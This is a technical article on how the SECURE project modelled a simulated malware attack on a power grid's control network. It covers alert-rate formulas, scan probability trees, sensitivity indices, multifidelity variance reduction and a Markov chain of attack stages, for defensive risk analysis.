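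The team therefore wrote formulas to use in place of the emulation for two steps of the attack, scanning and command and control. The command-and-control formulas covered 40 settings in 0.4 seconds, according to Pinar and colleagues, while the emulation needed 18 hours for the same settings with ten replicates each. *Experimental Validation of a Command and Control Traffic Detection Model*, a later journal article, reports a smaller speedup of between 70 and 3,000 times. Even a 70-fold speedup would reduce the 77 days to about one.

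### Alerts as random arrivals

Pinar and colleagues explain the command-and-control model by comparing the intrusion detector to a water filter. Harmless and toxic particles flow into a tank, and the filter catches most of the toxic ones and a few of the harmless ones. If water arrives faster than the filter can process it, a bypass valve opens and the excess flows through unfiltered.

Packets take the place of particles, and the model assumes that they arrive as a Poisson process, meaning independently of one another and at a steady average rate. If a detector inspects every packet and recognizes a fixed share of those that carry the malware's signature, the alerts are also a Poisson process. Their average rates are

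true alerts per second = k × m × f × d

false alerts per second = w × b × g × e

In the first line, k is the number of infected workstations, and m is the number of malware packets each sends per second. The share of those packets with the signature is f, and d is the share of signatures the detector recognizes. In the second line, w is the number of workstations, and b is the number of ordinary packets each sends per second. The share of those packets that happen to contain the same signature is g, and e is the share of those the detector flags.

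At the middle of the ranges the team considered, five infected workstations produce 5 × 7 × 0.15 × 0.95, or about five true alerts per second. Ordinary traffic from ten workstations produces 10 × 30 × 0.0001 × 0.95, or one false alert every 35 seconds.

The Poisson assumption also gives the whole distribution. If alerts arrive at an average rate a, the probability of at least n alerts by time t is

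P = 1 − Σ e^(−at) (at)^j / j!, summed over j from 0 to n − 1

A single infected workstation causes about one alert per second, so the chance of at least five alerts in the first five seconds is 56%. Estimating that chance to within 3 percentage points by emulation would take about 1,050 runs, or two days on one copy of the network.

Sandia's version works in time steps and adds a limit on the detector's capacity, which depends on its processors, its memory, the number of rules it applies and the other programs on the same machine. Ten workstations that each send 100 packets per second, at 200 bytes per packet, produce 200,000 bytes per second. A detector that can handle only half of that has to let the rest through. When it is overloaded, the alert count levels off rather than continuing to rise at half the usual rate. Pinar and colleagues explain that a badly overloaded detector may stop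 issuing alerts entirely until its memory buffer clears. A defender who sees the alerts stop therefore can't tell whether the malware has become inactive or the detector is overloaded.

### Scanning as a tree of probabilities

In *Cyber Threat Modeling & Validation*, Vugrin, Cruz and colleagues (2020) modeled the scanning step as a tree. Its root is the state before the scan, when all 24 field devices are still on the attacker's list. Four are vulnerable, eight refuse the connection and twelve don't respond. Each branch is one way the scan could continue and has a probability.

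Suppose that the attacker probes two devices at a time in random order. There are 276 possible pairs. Six consist of two vulnerable devices, 80 contain exactly one and 190 contain none, which gives probabilities of 2%, 29% and 69%. The tree then branches again, because any probe can time out. If that happens 10% of the time, the attacker finds exactly one vulnerable device in the first round with a probability of

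0.290 × 0.9 + 0.022 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.26

The second term covers pairs in which both devices are vulnerable but one probe fails. Devices that time out go back on the list, and the process repeats until the list is empty. The probability that the attacker has found, say, three vulnerable devices after a minute is the sum of the probabilities of all branches with that result.

The model also records which probes were refused. Applying the detector's alarm rule to each path gives the probability that the defender has noticed the scan by a given time. Including detection makes the tree much larger. To count only the devices found so far, a program could merge all paths that have the same devices left, but the alarm depends on when the refusals came, so the program must also keep the recent history.

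With 24 devices, the three types can come up in 1.3 billion different orders, and with twice as many of each type, in about 2 × 10¹⁹. Vugrin and colleagues list scale among their unsolved problems, and Pinar and colleagues recommend the model for small networks. Unlike the model, an emulation takes no longer to run as the number of possible orders grows.

### How closely the models matched the emulation

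The scanning model's average number of vulnerable devices found fell within the 95% confidence interval of the emulation's average over 1,000 runs, and Vugrin and colleagues report the same for both slow and fast scans. This is a strict check because so many runs make the interval narrow. Halfway through a random scan without lost packets, it extends only about 0.06 devices either side of the average. The predicted probabilities of detection also closely followed the emulated ones, for which the interval is at most about 3 percentage points either side. But the points along a curve don't independently confirm the model, because a run that is ahead after one minute will probably still be ahead ten seconds later.

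Most of the scanning model's probabilities come from counting combinations and from settings the team chose, so little in the model could be adjusted to match the emulation. Their agreement is therefore also evidence that the emulation was working properly. For example, a delay caused by an overloaded host should have made their results differ.

In the journal article, Pinar and colleagues report that estimates for the command-and-control model mostly fell within the 95% intervals, both in normal conditions and when the detector could not keep up. Some misses are expected, since even a perfect model would fall outside about one in twenty such intervals. They also compared the full distributions of alerts with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at each time step. In the case they show, the p-value dips to about 0.2 around the ninth step and never falls below 0.1. As in the comparison of the two testbeds,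 a high p-value does not establish agreement, and they do not state how many runs the test used. They made further comparisons at other settings and describe the model as a reasonable proxy.

### What the calibration leaves untested

The team calibrated the command-and-control model on an initial set of emulation runs and checked it on further ones. Using the same runs for both would have made the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-values too high.

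But if the virtual network delivers packets to the detector in larger blocks than a real one would, calibration builds that effect into the model, and the further emulation runs match the model because they share the effect. Only the scanning formulas have any support from physical equipment, and that support is indirect, since it comes from the emulation's agreement with real field devices.

The checks also did little to test the assumption of random arrivals, because the team's own scripts generated both the malware's messages and the background traffic. Real traffic often comes in bursts. Suppose a detector raises four alerts a minute on average. If they arrive independently, the chance of a minute without any is e⁻⁴, or 2%. If they come in bursts of four, with one burst a minute on average, the chance is e⁻¹, or 37%. Both cases have the same average, so comparing averages would not reveal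 the difference. Comparing distributions would, but only if the emulated traffic were as bursty as the real traffic.

Some of the inputs have a basis outside the testbed. The team examined recordings of traffic from Emotet, the malware that its script imitated, and found that the detector's rule recognized about 95% of the signatures in both real and imitated traffic. A different detector or malware would need new values and another check that the rates for real and imitated traffic agree.

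### Polynomial chaos expansion

A fast model lets an analyst ask which uncertain inputs matter most. SECURE used polynomial chaos expansion, which has nothing to do with chaos in the everyday sense. It approximates the output by a sum of polynomials in the inputs, chosen so that the terms are uncorrelated over the assumed input distributions:

Y ≈ α₀ + α₁ψ₁ + α₂ψ₂ + …

Every ψ after the constant term averages zero, so the mean of Y is α₀ and its variance is the sum of α² × E[ψ²] over the other terms (Smith, 2019). Once the analyst has the coefficients, they can calculate both without further runs.

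An invented example with two inputs, one discrete and one continuous, shows how it works. Suppose that the number of infected workstations, k, is between zero and four, with each number equally likely. Each infected workstation causes x alerts, where x can be anywhere between 4 and 10 with equal probability. The total is k × x. Let u = k − 2 and v = x − 7 be the distances from the averages. Then

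Y = (2 + u)(7 + v) = 14 + 7u + 2v + uv

This is already the expansion. The average is 14 alerts. The variance of u is 2 and that of v is 3, so the other terms contribute as follows:

| Term | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 7u (infected workstations) | 49 × 2 = 98 | 0.84 |
| 2v (alerts from each) | 4 × 3 = 12 | 0.10 |
| uv (interaction) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.05 |

The first two shares are main-effect indices, also known as first-order Sobol' indices. For an input X the index is

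S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

If the analyst could learn the true value of X, the variance of the output would fall, on average, by the share S. In the example, learning how many workstations are infected would remove 84% of the variance. The remaining 5% comes from the two inputs acting together, because extra alerts per workstation change the output more when more workstations are infected.

The polynomials have to suit the distribution of the inputs. Dakota's *Stochastic Expansion Methods*, a chapter of the manual for Sandia's uncertainty analysis software, matches families of polynomials to common continuous distributions, but these do not work unchanged for whole-number inputs. If u could take any value between −2 and 2 with equal probability, the quadratic polynomial would be u² − 4/3, which averages zero. Over the five whole numbers in that range, it averages 2/3, so α₀ would no longer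 be the mean. The correct polynomial for those five values is u² − 2. The SECURE team built such polynomials for its discrete inputs and combined them with the usual ones for continuous inputs.

A realistic model has no ready-made expansion, so the analyst runs the model at many sampled settings and fits the coefficients. A full third-order polynomial in 12 inputs has 455 coefficients, and estimating them all takes at least 455 settings, far more than the 120 given by the project's rule of ten per input. With ten replicates at each setting, the emulation would need more than eight days. The mathematical model would need about five seconds, so the team fitted its expansion to that instead.

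The method works best when the output changes smoothly. The curve of alerts against traffic bends sharply where a detector starts to drop packets, and a low-order polynomial smooths out the bend.

### The ranking of 12 inputs

Pinar and colleagues calculated main-effect indices for the number of alerts after five seconds. The first two columns of figures below give the assumed range of each input and the basis for that range.

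| Input | Assumed range | Basis | Index, all alerts | Index, false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected workstations | 0 to 10 | All possible values | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Malware packets per second from each | 4 to 10 | Published observations, recordings | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Share of malware packets with signature | 10% to 20% | Recordings, structure of traffic | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary packets per second per workstation | 5 to 100 | Limit of the traffic generator | 0.01 | 0.20 |
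| Share of ordinary packets with signature | 0.001% to 0.1% | Expert judgment | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Detector capacity, bytes per second | 100,000 to 1 million | Moderately sized network | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Processors busy with other programs | 0 to 7 | Number of processors | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Five other inputs | | | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sum | | | 0.98 | 0.72 |

Interactions account for only about 0.02 of the variance for all alerts, which is within rounding error, but 0.28 for false alerts. This is because the formula for false alerts multiplies the amount of ordinary traffic by the share that carries the signature, so a high share matters much more on a busy network. Learning either value would help, but learning both would remove nearly all the uncertainty about the expected number of false alerts.

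The two formulas for the alert rates also allow a rough check of the table. With the same ranges and no dropped packets, they give 0.47 and 0.23 for the two leading causes of false alerts and 0.31 for interactions, close to the published values. For true alerts, which make up nearly all the alerts, they give 0.74 for infected workstations, 0.11 for the traffic from each and 0.07 for the share with the signature. The order is the same as in the table, but infected workstations lead by less, for no obvious reason. Relying on the second decimal place would be unwise.

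The study aimed to find which factors most affect the detector's performance. The 0.87 does not really show which, because the number of infected workstations measures the size of the attack. It does show that the number of alerts is a good guide to how far an infection has spread, which helps a defender who has no other way to tell.

The indices also leave out chance, because they describe the expected number of alerts and not the random scatter of arrivals in a single run. This scatter makes up about 7% of the total variance in the count of all alerts, according to the simple formulas. It makes up roughly half of the variance between runs for false alerts, because they are so rare, averaging 0.3 in five seconds.

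### How the assumed ranges shape a ranking

Every index depends on the range of its input, and a wide range makes an input look important. Suppose the defender already knew that four to six workstations were infected, with the network and malware unchanged. The same formula would then give the number of infected workstations an index of only 0.20, behind the traffic from each (0.47) and the share with the signature (0.28).

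This matters most for false alerts. The team found no published values for the leading input, the share of ordinary packets that happen to carry the signature, so it relied on expert judgment and allowed a hundredfold range. If the experts had instead chosen 0.01% to 0.1%, the share's index would fall from the table's 0.51 to about 0.31, and the amount of ordinary traffic would rank first at 0.49. The 0.51 is best read as a reason to measure the share on a real network.

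Other ranges are also debatable. The team used expert judgment to set how far the detector's actual rate of dropped packets might differ from the calculated rate. For the detection rates, the team widened a single observed average of 95% to a range of 90% to 99%. The justification for the upper limit on ordinary traffic refers to 20 workstations, although the study has ten. Detector capacity seems unimportant partly because overload is uncommon within the assumed ranges. Even at the lowest capacity, each workstation has to send nearly 50 average-sized packets per second before the detector falls behind, unless other programs are using the detector's processors.

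Schöbi and Sudret (2017) address this problem in *Global sensitivity analysis in the context of imprecise probabilities (p-boxes)* by putting upper and lower bounds on each input's probability distribution instead of specifying it exactly. Repeating the ranking with several plausible ranges is a simpler precaution and takes very little computing time with a model this fast.

Ranking inputs by influence still helps researchers decide which to leave out. Sandia National Laboratories' *Uncertainty Quantification* page describes a model of uranium fuel in which only about ten of more than 180 inputs had much influence. The page also analyzes a web server behind four routers, where the links on one path largely determined how many requests the server could answer and another link hardly mattered. The SECURE team used its ranking to choose which inputs to vary in later emulation runs. It combined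 the results of those runs with results from the formulas to narrow the error bars.

### From attacked devices to lost load

The last step of the attack is harder to reduce to a formula, because the damage depends on how electricity flows through the rest of the grid. Pinar and colleagues estimated the damage by coupling emulated control equipment to a simulated power grid. They used a part of the synthetic Texas model with 49 field devices and made 800 runs, each with 30 seconds of normal operation followed by two minutes of attack. Between runs they varied the malware's timing and which devices it attacked. They switched off the relays' protective functions to make the malware's effect easier to see, so the results do not predict what a protected grid would lose.

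The average loss rose with the number of devices attacked, but the results varied greatly, especially for small groups. Four devices could cause very different losses depending on which four they were. A line through the averages was therefore a poor guide to any particular attack, and the team also fitted lines to percentiles. For the 95th percentile it obtained

lost load = 440.18 + 27.10 × number of devices

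in what one of its plots calls normalized units. With ten devices attacked, for example, the formula gives 711, a level that about 95% of such attacks should stay below.

The method, quantile regression, penalizes runs above and below the line unequally. For the 95th percentile, a run above the line counts 19 times as much as one equally far below it, which pushes the line up until about 5% of runs remain above it.

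Pinar and colleagues chose this percentile because planners care most about bad outcomes, and because it gives studies of the whole attack a loss that is severe but less extreme than the worst case. They also say there is less variance around the upper lines, but this is a weaker argument, since the outcomes are as scattered as before and an extreme percentile is usually harder to estimate than an average. Only about 40 of the 800 runs lie above the line, which would be fewer than one per group size if the runs were spread evenly over sizes from 1 to 49. The formula also can't hold for very small attacks, because it gives a loss of 440 when the malware attacks nothing.

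The 95th percentile describes the team's sample of attacks, but a capable attacker would not choose devices at random. In a separate SECURE study of a standard test grid with 118 buses, Pinar and colleagues compared 1,000 random attacks of each size with the worst attack that an optimization method could find. The worst attacks could be significantly more severe than even the most extreme random ones. The 95th percentile may therefore understate the severity of an attack by someone who knows the grid.

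## Combining a few costly runs with many cheap ones

An emulation runs the real software, but a team that can run only 40 settings may happen to draw too many busy networks. Simple formulas that take a hundredth of a second can be calculated for thousands of settings, though their average may be wrong. The SECURE team combined the two in a multifidelity estimate, which takes the average from the emulation and uses the formulas to correct it for an unrepresentative draw of settings.

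### How the correction works

Suppose a team emulates 40 randomly chosen settings and counts an average of 22 alerts per setting. The formula model predicts an average of 30 for the same 40 settings and 27 for thousands of others drawn from the same distributions. The formulas overestimate the alerts, but the gap of 3 between their averages shows that the 40 settings produce more alerts than average. If each extra alert the formulas predict goes with 0.8 extra alerts in the emulation, the team should lower its emulated average by 0.8 × 3, from 22 to 19.6.

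Statisticians call the cheap model's output a control variate. Let Q be the emulation's result at a random setting and L the cheap model's result at the same setting. The team runs both models at N settings and the cheap one at rN settings in total, including those N. (In earlier formulas, r was the number of replicates; here it is the ratio of cheap to costly samples.) The estimate is

Q̂ = Q̄(N) + α × [L̄(N) − L̄(rN)]

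where each bar is an average over the number of settings in parentheses and α is a weight. Both averages in the brackets have the same expected value, so the brackets average zero and the expected value of Q̂ is that of Q. This holds for any fixed weight and however biased the cheap model is. Formulas that doubled every count would do no harm, because the method relies on correlation, which measures how strongly two outputs vary together as the inputs change.

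Gorodetsky, Geraci and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalized Approximate Control Variate Framework for Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification*, derive the best weight for any number of cheap models. With one cheap model, the algebra is short. The large sample contains the small one, so

Var[L̄(N) − L̄(rN)] = ((r − 1)/r) × Var(L)/N

Cov[Q̄(N), L̄(N) − L̄(rN)] = ((r − 1)/r) × Cov(Q, L)/N

and therefore

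Var(Q̂) = (1/N) × [Var(Q) + ((r − 1)/r) × (α²Var(L) + 2αCov(Q, L))]

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best weight, α = −Cov(Q, L)/Var(L), which is −0.8 in the example. With this weight,

Var(Q̂) = (Var(Q)/N) × (1 − ((r − 1)/r)ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between Q and L. Even with unlimited cheap runs, the variance can't fall below 1 − ρ² of its original value. A correlation of 0.9 removes at most 81% of the variance, which narrows the error bars by 56%.

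### The sign of the weight

SECURE's final report writes the estimate in the same form, with a plus sign before α and the small-sample average first in the brackets. The best weight is then negative whenever the two models rise and fall together. Pinar and colleagues write that α approaches 1 at later times and that 1 is the value for perfect correlation and equal variances, but in the printed formula that value should be −1. Using +1 instead would move the estimate in the wrong direction and, with a large r, make its variance four times that of the emulation alone.

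The team almost certainly used the right sign in its calculations, since the variances it reports fall steeply. It probably swapped the terms in the brackets or dropped a minus sign when writing up. *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot sampling* (Stanley, Coons and colleagues, 2026) has the same mismatch. Anyone who programs the estimate from either source should check that the variance goes down.

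### When a cheap model is worth running

Let w be the cost of one cheap sample as a share of one costly sample. The total cost is then N(1 + rw), and for a fixed budget the variance is smallest when

r = √(ρ² / (w(1 − ρ²)))

At that ratio, the variance is (√(1 − ρ²) + √(wρ²))² times what the team would get by spending the whole budget on emulation. If this factor exceeds 1, the team would get a lower variance without the cheap model.

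| Correlation | Largest possible cut in variance | A cheap sample must cost less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 7% of a costly one |
| 0.7 | 49% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 39% |
| 0.98 | 96% | 67% |

Network formulas pass the cost test easily, so correlation decides how much they help.

### SECURE's 40 settings

The team applied the method to the number of alerts in its command-and-control study. It varied five inputs: the total amounts of ordinary and malware traffic, the share of each that carried the malware's signature, and the detector's memory. It drew 40 combinations of these inputs and emulated each one ten times. These 400 runs took 18 hours, compared with 0.4 seconds for the formulas.

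One emulated setting, with its ten runs, therefore took as much computing time as 162,000 evaluations of the formulas. The team chose a ratio r of 2,171 formula evaluations per emulated setting, or 86,840 for the 40 settings. These evaluations took about 14 minutes, as long as 0.53 of an emulated setting, so the whole study took the computing time of 40.53 settings.

The best ratio of evaluations to emulated settings depends only on cost and correlation. It was highest at ten seconds because the correlation was highest then, although Pinar and colleagues attribute the large number of evaluations to the growth of the variance over time. Working backward from the ratio of 2,171 gives a squared correlation of 0.967 at that time and a variance factor of 0.034. With only 100 evaluations per emulated setting, the factor would have been 0.043, so the team could have managed with far fewer.

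The factors for one and five seconds in the next table are extrapolated from figures in a talk by Geraci, Swiler and Debusschere (2021), *MultiFidelity UQ sampling for Stochastic Simulations*.

| Time | Variance factor | Width of interval, compared with emulation alone | Emulated settings needed for the same precision without formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.29 | 54% | About 140 |
| 5 seconds | 0.053 | 23% | About 750 |
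| 10 seconds | 0.034 | 18% | About 1,200 |

Emulating 1,200 settings ten times each would take about three weeks. The team reported 99.7% confidence intervals, which extend about three standard errors on either side of the average. At later times, the standard deviation between settings approached 92% of the average number of alerts. The interval from 40 emulated settings alone is then about ±43% of the average, and the combined estimate narrows it to about ±8%.

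The method removes less variance at one second because alerts are rare. The formulas for alert rates give about 0.4 alerts per second over the assumed ranges, so most runs have no alerts by the end of the first second, and the average of ten runs depends largely on chance. The randomness of arrivals alone would leave roughly a third of the variance at one second, a tenth at five and a twentieth at ten. That is enough to explain all the variance the estimate failed to remove, so better formulas would probably not have helped much.

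### Noise and the choice of 274 replicates

SECURE's formulas can calculate the expected number of alerts directly. Many cheap models can't, and instead produce a different random result in each run. Geraci, Swiler and Debusschere worked out what this noise does to the correlation. The noise in one model is independent of the noise in the other, so it leaves their covariance alone but raises both variances. If ρ₀ is the correlation without noise, the squared correlation falls to

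ρ² = ρ₀² × V₁/(V₁ + s₁²/n₁) × V₂/(V₂ + s₂²/n₂)

Here V is the variance between settings, s² is the variance between replicates, and n is the number of replicates at each setting, for the costly model (1) and the cheap one (2).

Their test problem shows how much noise can lower the correlation between the two models. The high-fidelity model is 5x⁵ and the low-fidelity one is x³, with x between −1 and 1 and noise added to both. The squared correlation is 0.95 without the noise, but 0.10 with it when each model is run once per setting. It rises to 0.58 with ten runs of each and to 0.90 with a hundred.

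Running more replicates of the fast model at each setting improves the correlation but takes more computing time. To find the best compromise, the researchers kept the 400 emulation runs and made the command-and-control formulas produce individual random outcomes, which took a thousandth of a second each. The best number of replicates was between 100 and 300, depending on the time in the scenario. They used 274, the best number at one second into the scenario, for all three times.

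| Cheap replicates per setting | Cheap settings per emulated setting | Total cost, in emulated settings | Variance factor at 1 second | At 5 seconds | At 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,762 | 41 | 0.425 | 0.091 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 11,537 | 43 | 0.424 | 0.090 | 0.049 |
| 274 | 421 | 43 | 0.297 | 0.056 | 0.034 |

With 274 replicates, the variance fell by about 70% to 97%, compared with roughly 60% to 95% with ten. Using the same extra budget for more settings barely reduced the variance further. At such high ratios, (r − 1)/r is already close to 1, so only a better correlation can help. The final report's text places the best performance at one second, but the largest reduction was at ten seconds.

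The replicates were unnecessary for this model because the exact formulas reached the same factor at ten seconds with a total compute of 40.53 instead of 43. The study is more useful as a guide for simulators without exact formulas for their averages. Geraci and colleagues treat it as a case of "model tuning", which means adjusting the low-fidelity model to improve its correlation with the high-fidelity one. A later Sandia paper, *Analysis of the Challenges in Developing Sample-Based Multi-fidelity Estimators*, extends the theory to compare how noise affects different multifidelity methods.

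The emulation's own noise remains, however good the cheap model is. If the cheap model is free of noise and r is large, the standard error of the combined estimate is given by

SE² = (1 − ρ₀²)V₁/N + s₁²/(Nn₁)

The cheap model reduces only the first term, the variance between settings. A team that repeats one fixed setting has no such variance, so a cheap model can't help.

The formula also helps in judging SECURE's large gain, which is measured against a plan that ran each of 40 settings ten times. Running 400 settings once each, with no formulas, would have cut the variance at ten seconds to between 10% and 13% of its original value. Adding the formulas to that plan would have done at least as well as the published estimate. The team did need some replicates, though, to measure the noise.

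### A network simulator as the cheap model

A simulator can take the place of formulas. In an earlier talk, *Exploration of Multifidelity Approaches for Uncertainty Quantification in Network Applications* (2019), Geraci, Swiler and colleagues used the simulator ns-3 in two problems with one client and one server. They estimated how many web requests the client completes per second.

In the first problem, ns-3 ran both the slow version of the simulation and the fast ones. The slow version fetched a 16-megabyte page 100 times and took 20 minutes. One fast version fetched a one-megabyte page and took 50 seconds. Another requested a 500-byte page ten times and took 0.15 seconds. The uncertain inputs were the speed and delay of the link.

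In the second, the costly result came from minimega, averaged over ten repetitions of 100 requests. The link speed ranged from 5 to 500 megabits per second and the page size from 500 bytes to 16 megabytes. The researchers tried two versions of ns-3:

| Cheap model | Cost relative to emulation | Correlation with emulation | Cheap runs per costly run | Reported variance factor | Limit with unlimited cheap runs |
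|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests, 50-millisecond delay | 0.016 | 0.86 | 4.69 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 1 request, 5-millisecond delay | 0.002 | 0.90 | 10.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The version that needed less computation also had the higher correlation, so an analyst should measure the correlation rather than assume a more detailed simulation will be better. In the researchers' example, 500 emulated results and 5,415 runs of that ns-3 version took as much computation as 511 emulated results.

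The reported numbers are slightly inconsistent. With a correlation of 0.90 and a ratio of 10.83, the variance factor should be 0.26, not 0.23. Both ratios in the table match the formula for the best r only if ρ² and 1 − ρ² are swapped. The correct ratio for the faster version is about 46, which gives a factor of 0.21, or 0.23 after allowing for the computation the extra runs need. That may explain the reported figure. The conclusion holds with either ratio, because 46 runs of the faster version still need less than a tenth of the computation of one emulated result. Swiler and colleagues later described the gain as a fourfold reduction in variance for the same budget.

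Using both versions of ns-3 might help further, but the two had a correlation of 0.99, so the second adds little information. Gorodetsky and colleagues proved that several established methods can never do better than the best single low-compute model, however many others they include, and devised sampling plans that can do better.

A 2021 journal article from the project, *Exploration of multifidelity UQ sampling strategies for computer network applications*, covers several network problems of increasing difficulty. The multifidelity estimate was more efficient than plain random sampling in all of them. The results are encouraging, but a client fetching pages from a server is a much simpler system than a company under attack, where a small change in timing can determine whether the next step of the attack happens.

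### What a small pilot can get wrong

The best weight and the best ratio both depend on a correlation that analysts must estimate from a pilot, a small set of settings at which they run both models. SECURE's pilot had 40 settings. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the variance factor is about 0.02 to 0.06 at ten seconds and about 0.16 to 0.48 at one second. The team's published intervals around its averages do not include this uncertainty.

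Many pilots are much smaller. Stanley and colleagues say analysts often have the resources for only 5 to 20 samples. With five samples, an observed correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. In their tests with several models that are quick to run, the more flexible methods could understate the true variance by a factor of ten when the pilot was small. A simpler method that uses fewer of the estimated correlations gave far more realistic error bars, even with about five pilot samples. Stanley and colleagues also propose adjusting the estimated correlation to guard against the worst plausible case, which improved results on a NASA spacecraft-landing problem.

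SECURE used the same 40 settings to estimate the weight and to calculate the result. This saved money, but the proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes a weight fixed in advance. Fitting the weight to the same data can introduce a small bias and makes the calculated variance too low. If results are normally distributed, the true variance with 40 settings is about 3% higher than it would be with the ideal weight, and with five settings it is 50% higher. Alert counts are skewed, so the increase for SECURE may have been somewhat larger than 3%.

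*Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest* (2026) describes a more cautious procedure. It counts the pilot as part of the budget and uses the low-fidelity model only if the pilot results suggest a smaller error than high-fidelity runs alone would give. If the low-fidelity model fails this test, the pilot has still used up part of the budget.

SECURE's calculations also cover only averages. Planners often care most about rare, extreme outcomes, which Geraci and colleagues listed as future work in 2019. *Covariance Expressions for Multi-Fidelity Sampling with Multi-Output, Multi-Statistic Estimators* (2023) gives formulas for estimating several outputs and several statistics at once.

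### Errors in the emulation itself

The combined estimate is unbiased for the emulation's average, which may differ from the real network's. Geraci and colleagues say in their 2019 talk that they assume the emulation has no bias and aim only to reduce variance.

If the assumption is wrong, the smaller variance makes the error bars more misleading. In the earlier intrusion-detector example, 40 traffic levels with ten replicates each gave a standard error of 0.96 seconds. A noise-free low-fidelity model with a squared correlation of 0.95 would reduce it to 0.36 seconds. If the virtual network delays every alarm by 5 seconds, the estimate would still be 5 seconds too high, but the true value would lie about 14 standard errors away instead of about five.

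Cheap runs can't reveal this error, because the estimate tracks the emulation's results even if the formulas are right. Finding it takes better data. In *Design of Experiments for Cyber Experimentation*, Swiler, Stickland and Tarman call how far anyone can validate cyber experiments an open research question.

The same algebra could, however, combine a few runs on physical machines with many runs of the emulation. Gorodetsky and colleagues mention physical experiments as a possible source of data. The estimate would then be unbiased for the physical lab, even if the emulation delayed every alarm. To benefit, a team would have to vary the settings of the lab and the emulation together. The Texas A&M comparison repeated four fixed scenarios 1,000 times each, so within a scenario the emulation had no variation between settings to predict.

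## From single steps to the success of a whole attack

An emulation can estimate an attacker's chance of getting past a single detector, but a utility wants to know how likely the whole attack is to succeed. To estimate this, the SECURE team linked the stages of an attack in a Markov chain, much as Crussell's team had done with system calls. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) explains how they built it.

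They started from GPLADD, a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a series of resources. Each step takes the attacker a random amount of time, and the defender can take back control after detecting the attack. The Markov chain approximates this game and is quicker to analyze.

### Nine states from first contact to readiness

In each one-hour time step, the attacker advances to the next state, stays in the same one or returns to the start. Outkin and colleagues assumed that any detection ends the attempt, so an attacker detected in the last state loses all earlier progress.

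| State | Return to start | Stay | Advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2. Deliver an email | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 3. Victim follows a link | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 4. Malicious code runs | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5. Locate the engineer's workstation | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 6. Contact the command-and-control server | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 7. Move to the workstation | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
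| 8. Find vulnerable field devices | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 9. Ready to attack the grid | 0.05 | 0.95 | – |

To fill in a row, the researchers estimated the attacker's chance of finishing the step within an hour and multiplied it by the chance of escaping detection. For state 8, the figures imply a 64% chance of finishing and a 50% chance of escaping detection, so the attacker's chance of advancing is 0.64 × 0.5, or 32%. These numbers came from published research and expert judgment, and Outkin and colleagues call them rough approximations.

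The researchers built a second version from tests by MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization whose ATT&CK catalog classifies attackers' methods. In those tests, MITRE imitated the hacking group APT3 against security products from 12 vendors. If seven of the 12 products detected a step, the researchers set its detection probability at 7/12, or 0.58. They modeled three levels of defender, from one who recognizes only known signs of malware to one who can also interpret ambiguous alerts.

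MITRE's evaluations were not designed to supply such probabilities. MITRE does not score or rank the products, and SC Magazine's *How the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK evaluations work* explains that the tests are meant to show how a product works, not how well. A detection rate also means little without a false-positive rate, which MITRE began tracking only in a later round, according to Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. In one recent round, MITRE found that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

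By the end of the project, the team had its own numbers for states 6 and 8, from emulation and the mathematical models. Pinar and colleagues combined them with probabilities from the vendor tests, published research and experts:

| Step | Condition | Time step | Advance | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command and control | Detector keeps up | 16 seconds | 0.435 | 0.565 |
| Command and control | Detector drops packets | 16 seconds | 0.628 | 0.372 |
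| Scan for field devices | Fast attacker | 30 seconds | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Scan for field devices | Slow attacker | 61 seconds | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The slow attacker took twice as long and did no better by this measure. If each figure came from 1,000 runs, the gap between 0.31 and 0.30 is half a standard error.

The estimated chance of detecting command and control varies widely by source. It is 5% in the version based on experts and literature, 8% or 17% in the vendor data, depending on the defender, and 57% in the emulation. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in what counts as detection, since SECURE's emulation had no human analyst who might overlook an alarm. The choice of source affects this estimate far more than the number of runs does.

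### Three measures of an attacker's success

The chain produces three numbers that are easy to confuse: the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the average time until an attempt succeeds, and the long-run share of time that the attacker spends in the ready state.

If an attacker in some state advances with probability a and returns to the start with probability b, the chance of eventually getting through is a/(a + b), because waiting only delays the outcome. Multiplying these chances for states 2 to 8 gives the probability P that one attempt reaches the ready state:

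P = 0.95 × 0.253 × 0.75 × 0.653 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.390 = 0.039

Outkin and colleagues also put this at about 4%. Most attempts fail early, so the average attempt lasts only 3.9 hours. An attacker who keeps trying therefore reaches the ready state after an average of M = 3.9/0.039, or about 100 hours. At a detection rate of 5% an hour, the attacker then stays there for R = 1/0.05, or 20 hours on average. The long-run share of time in the ready state is

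R / (R + M) = 20 / (20 + 100) = 17%

Improving the defense at different steps changes these measures by very different amounts:

| Change in hourly detection | Success per attempt | Mean time to success | Share of time ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 100 hours | 17% |
| Command and control, 5% to 10% | 3.7% | 105 hours | 16% |
| Scan, 50% to 60% | 3.0% | 131 hours | 13% |
| Ready state, 5% to 10% | 3.9% | 100 hours | 9% |

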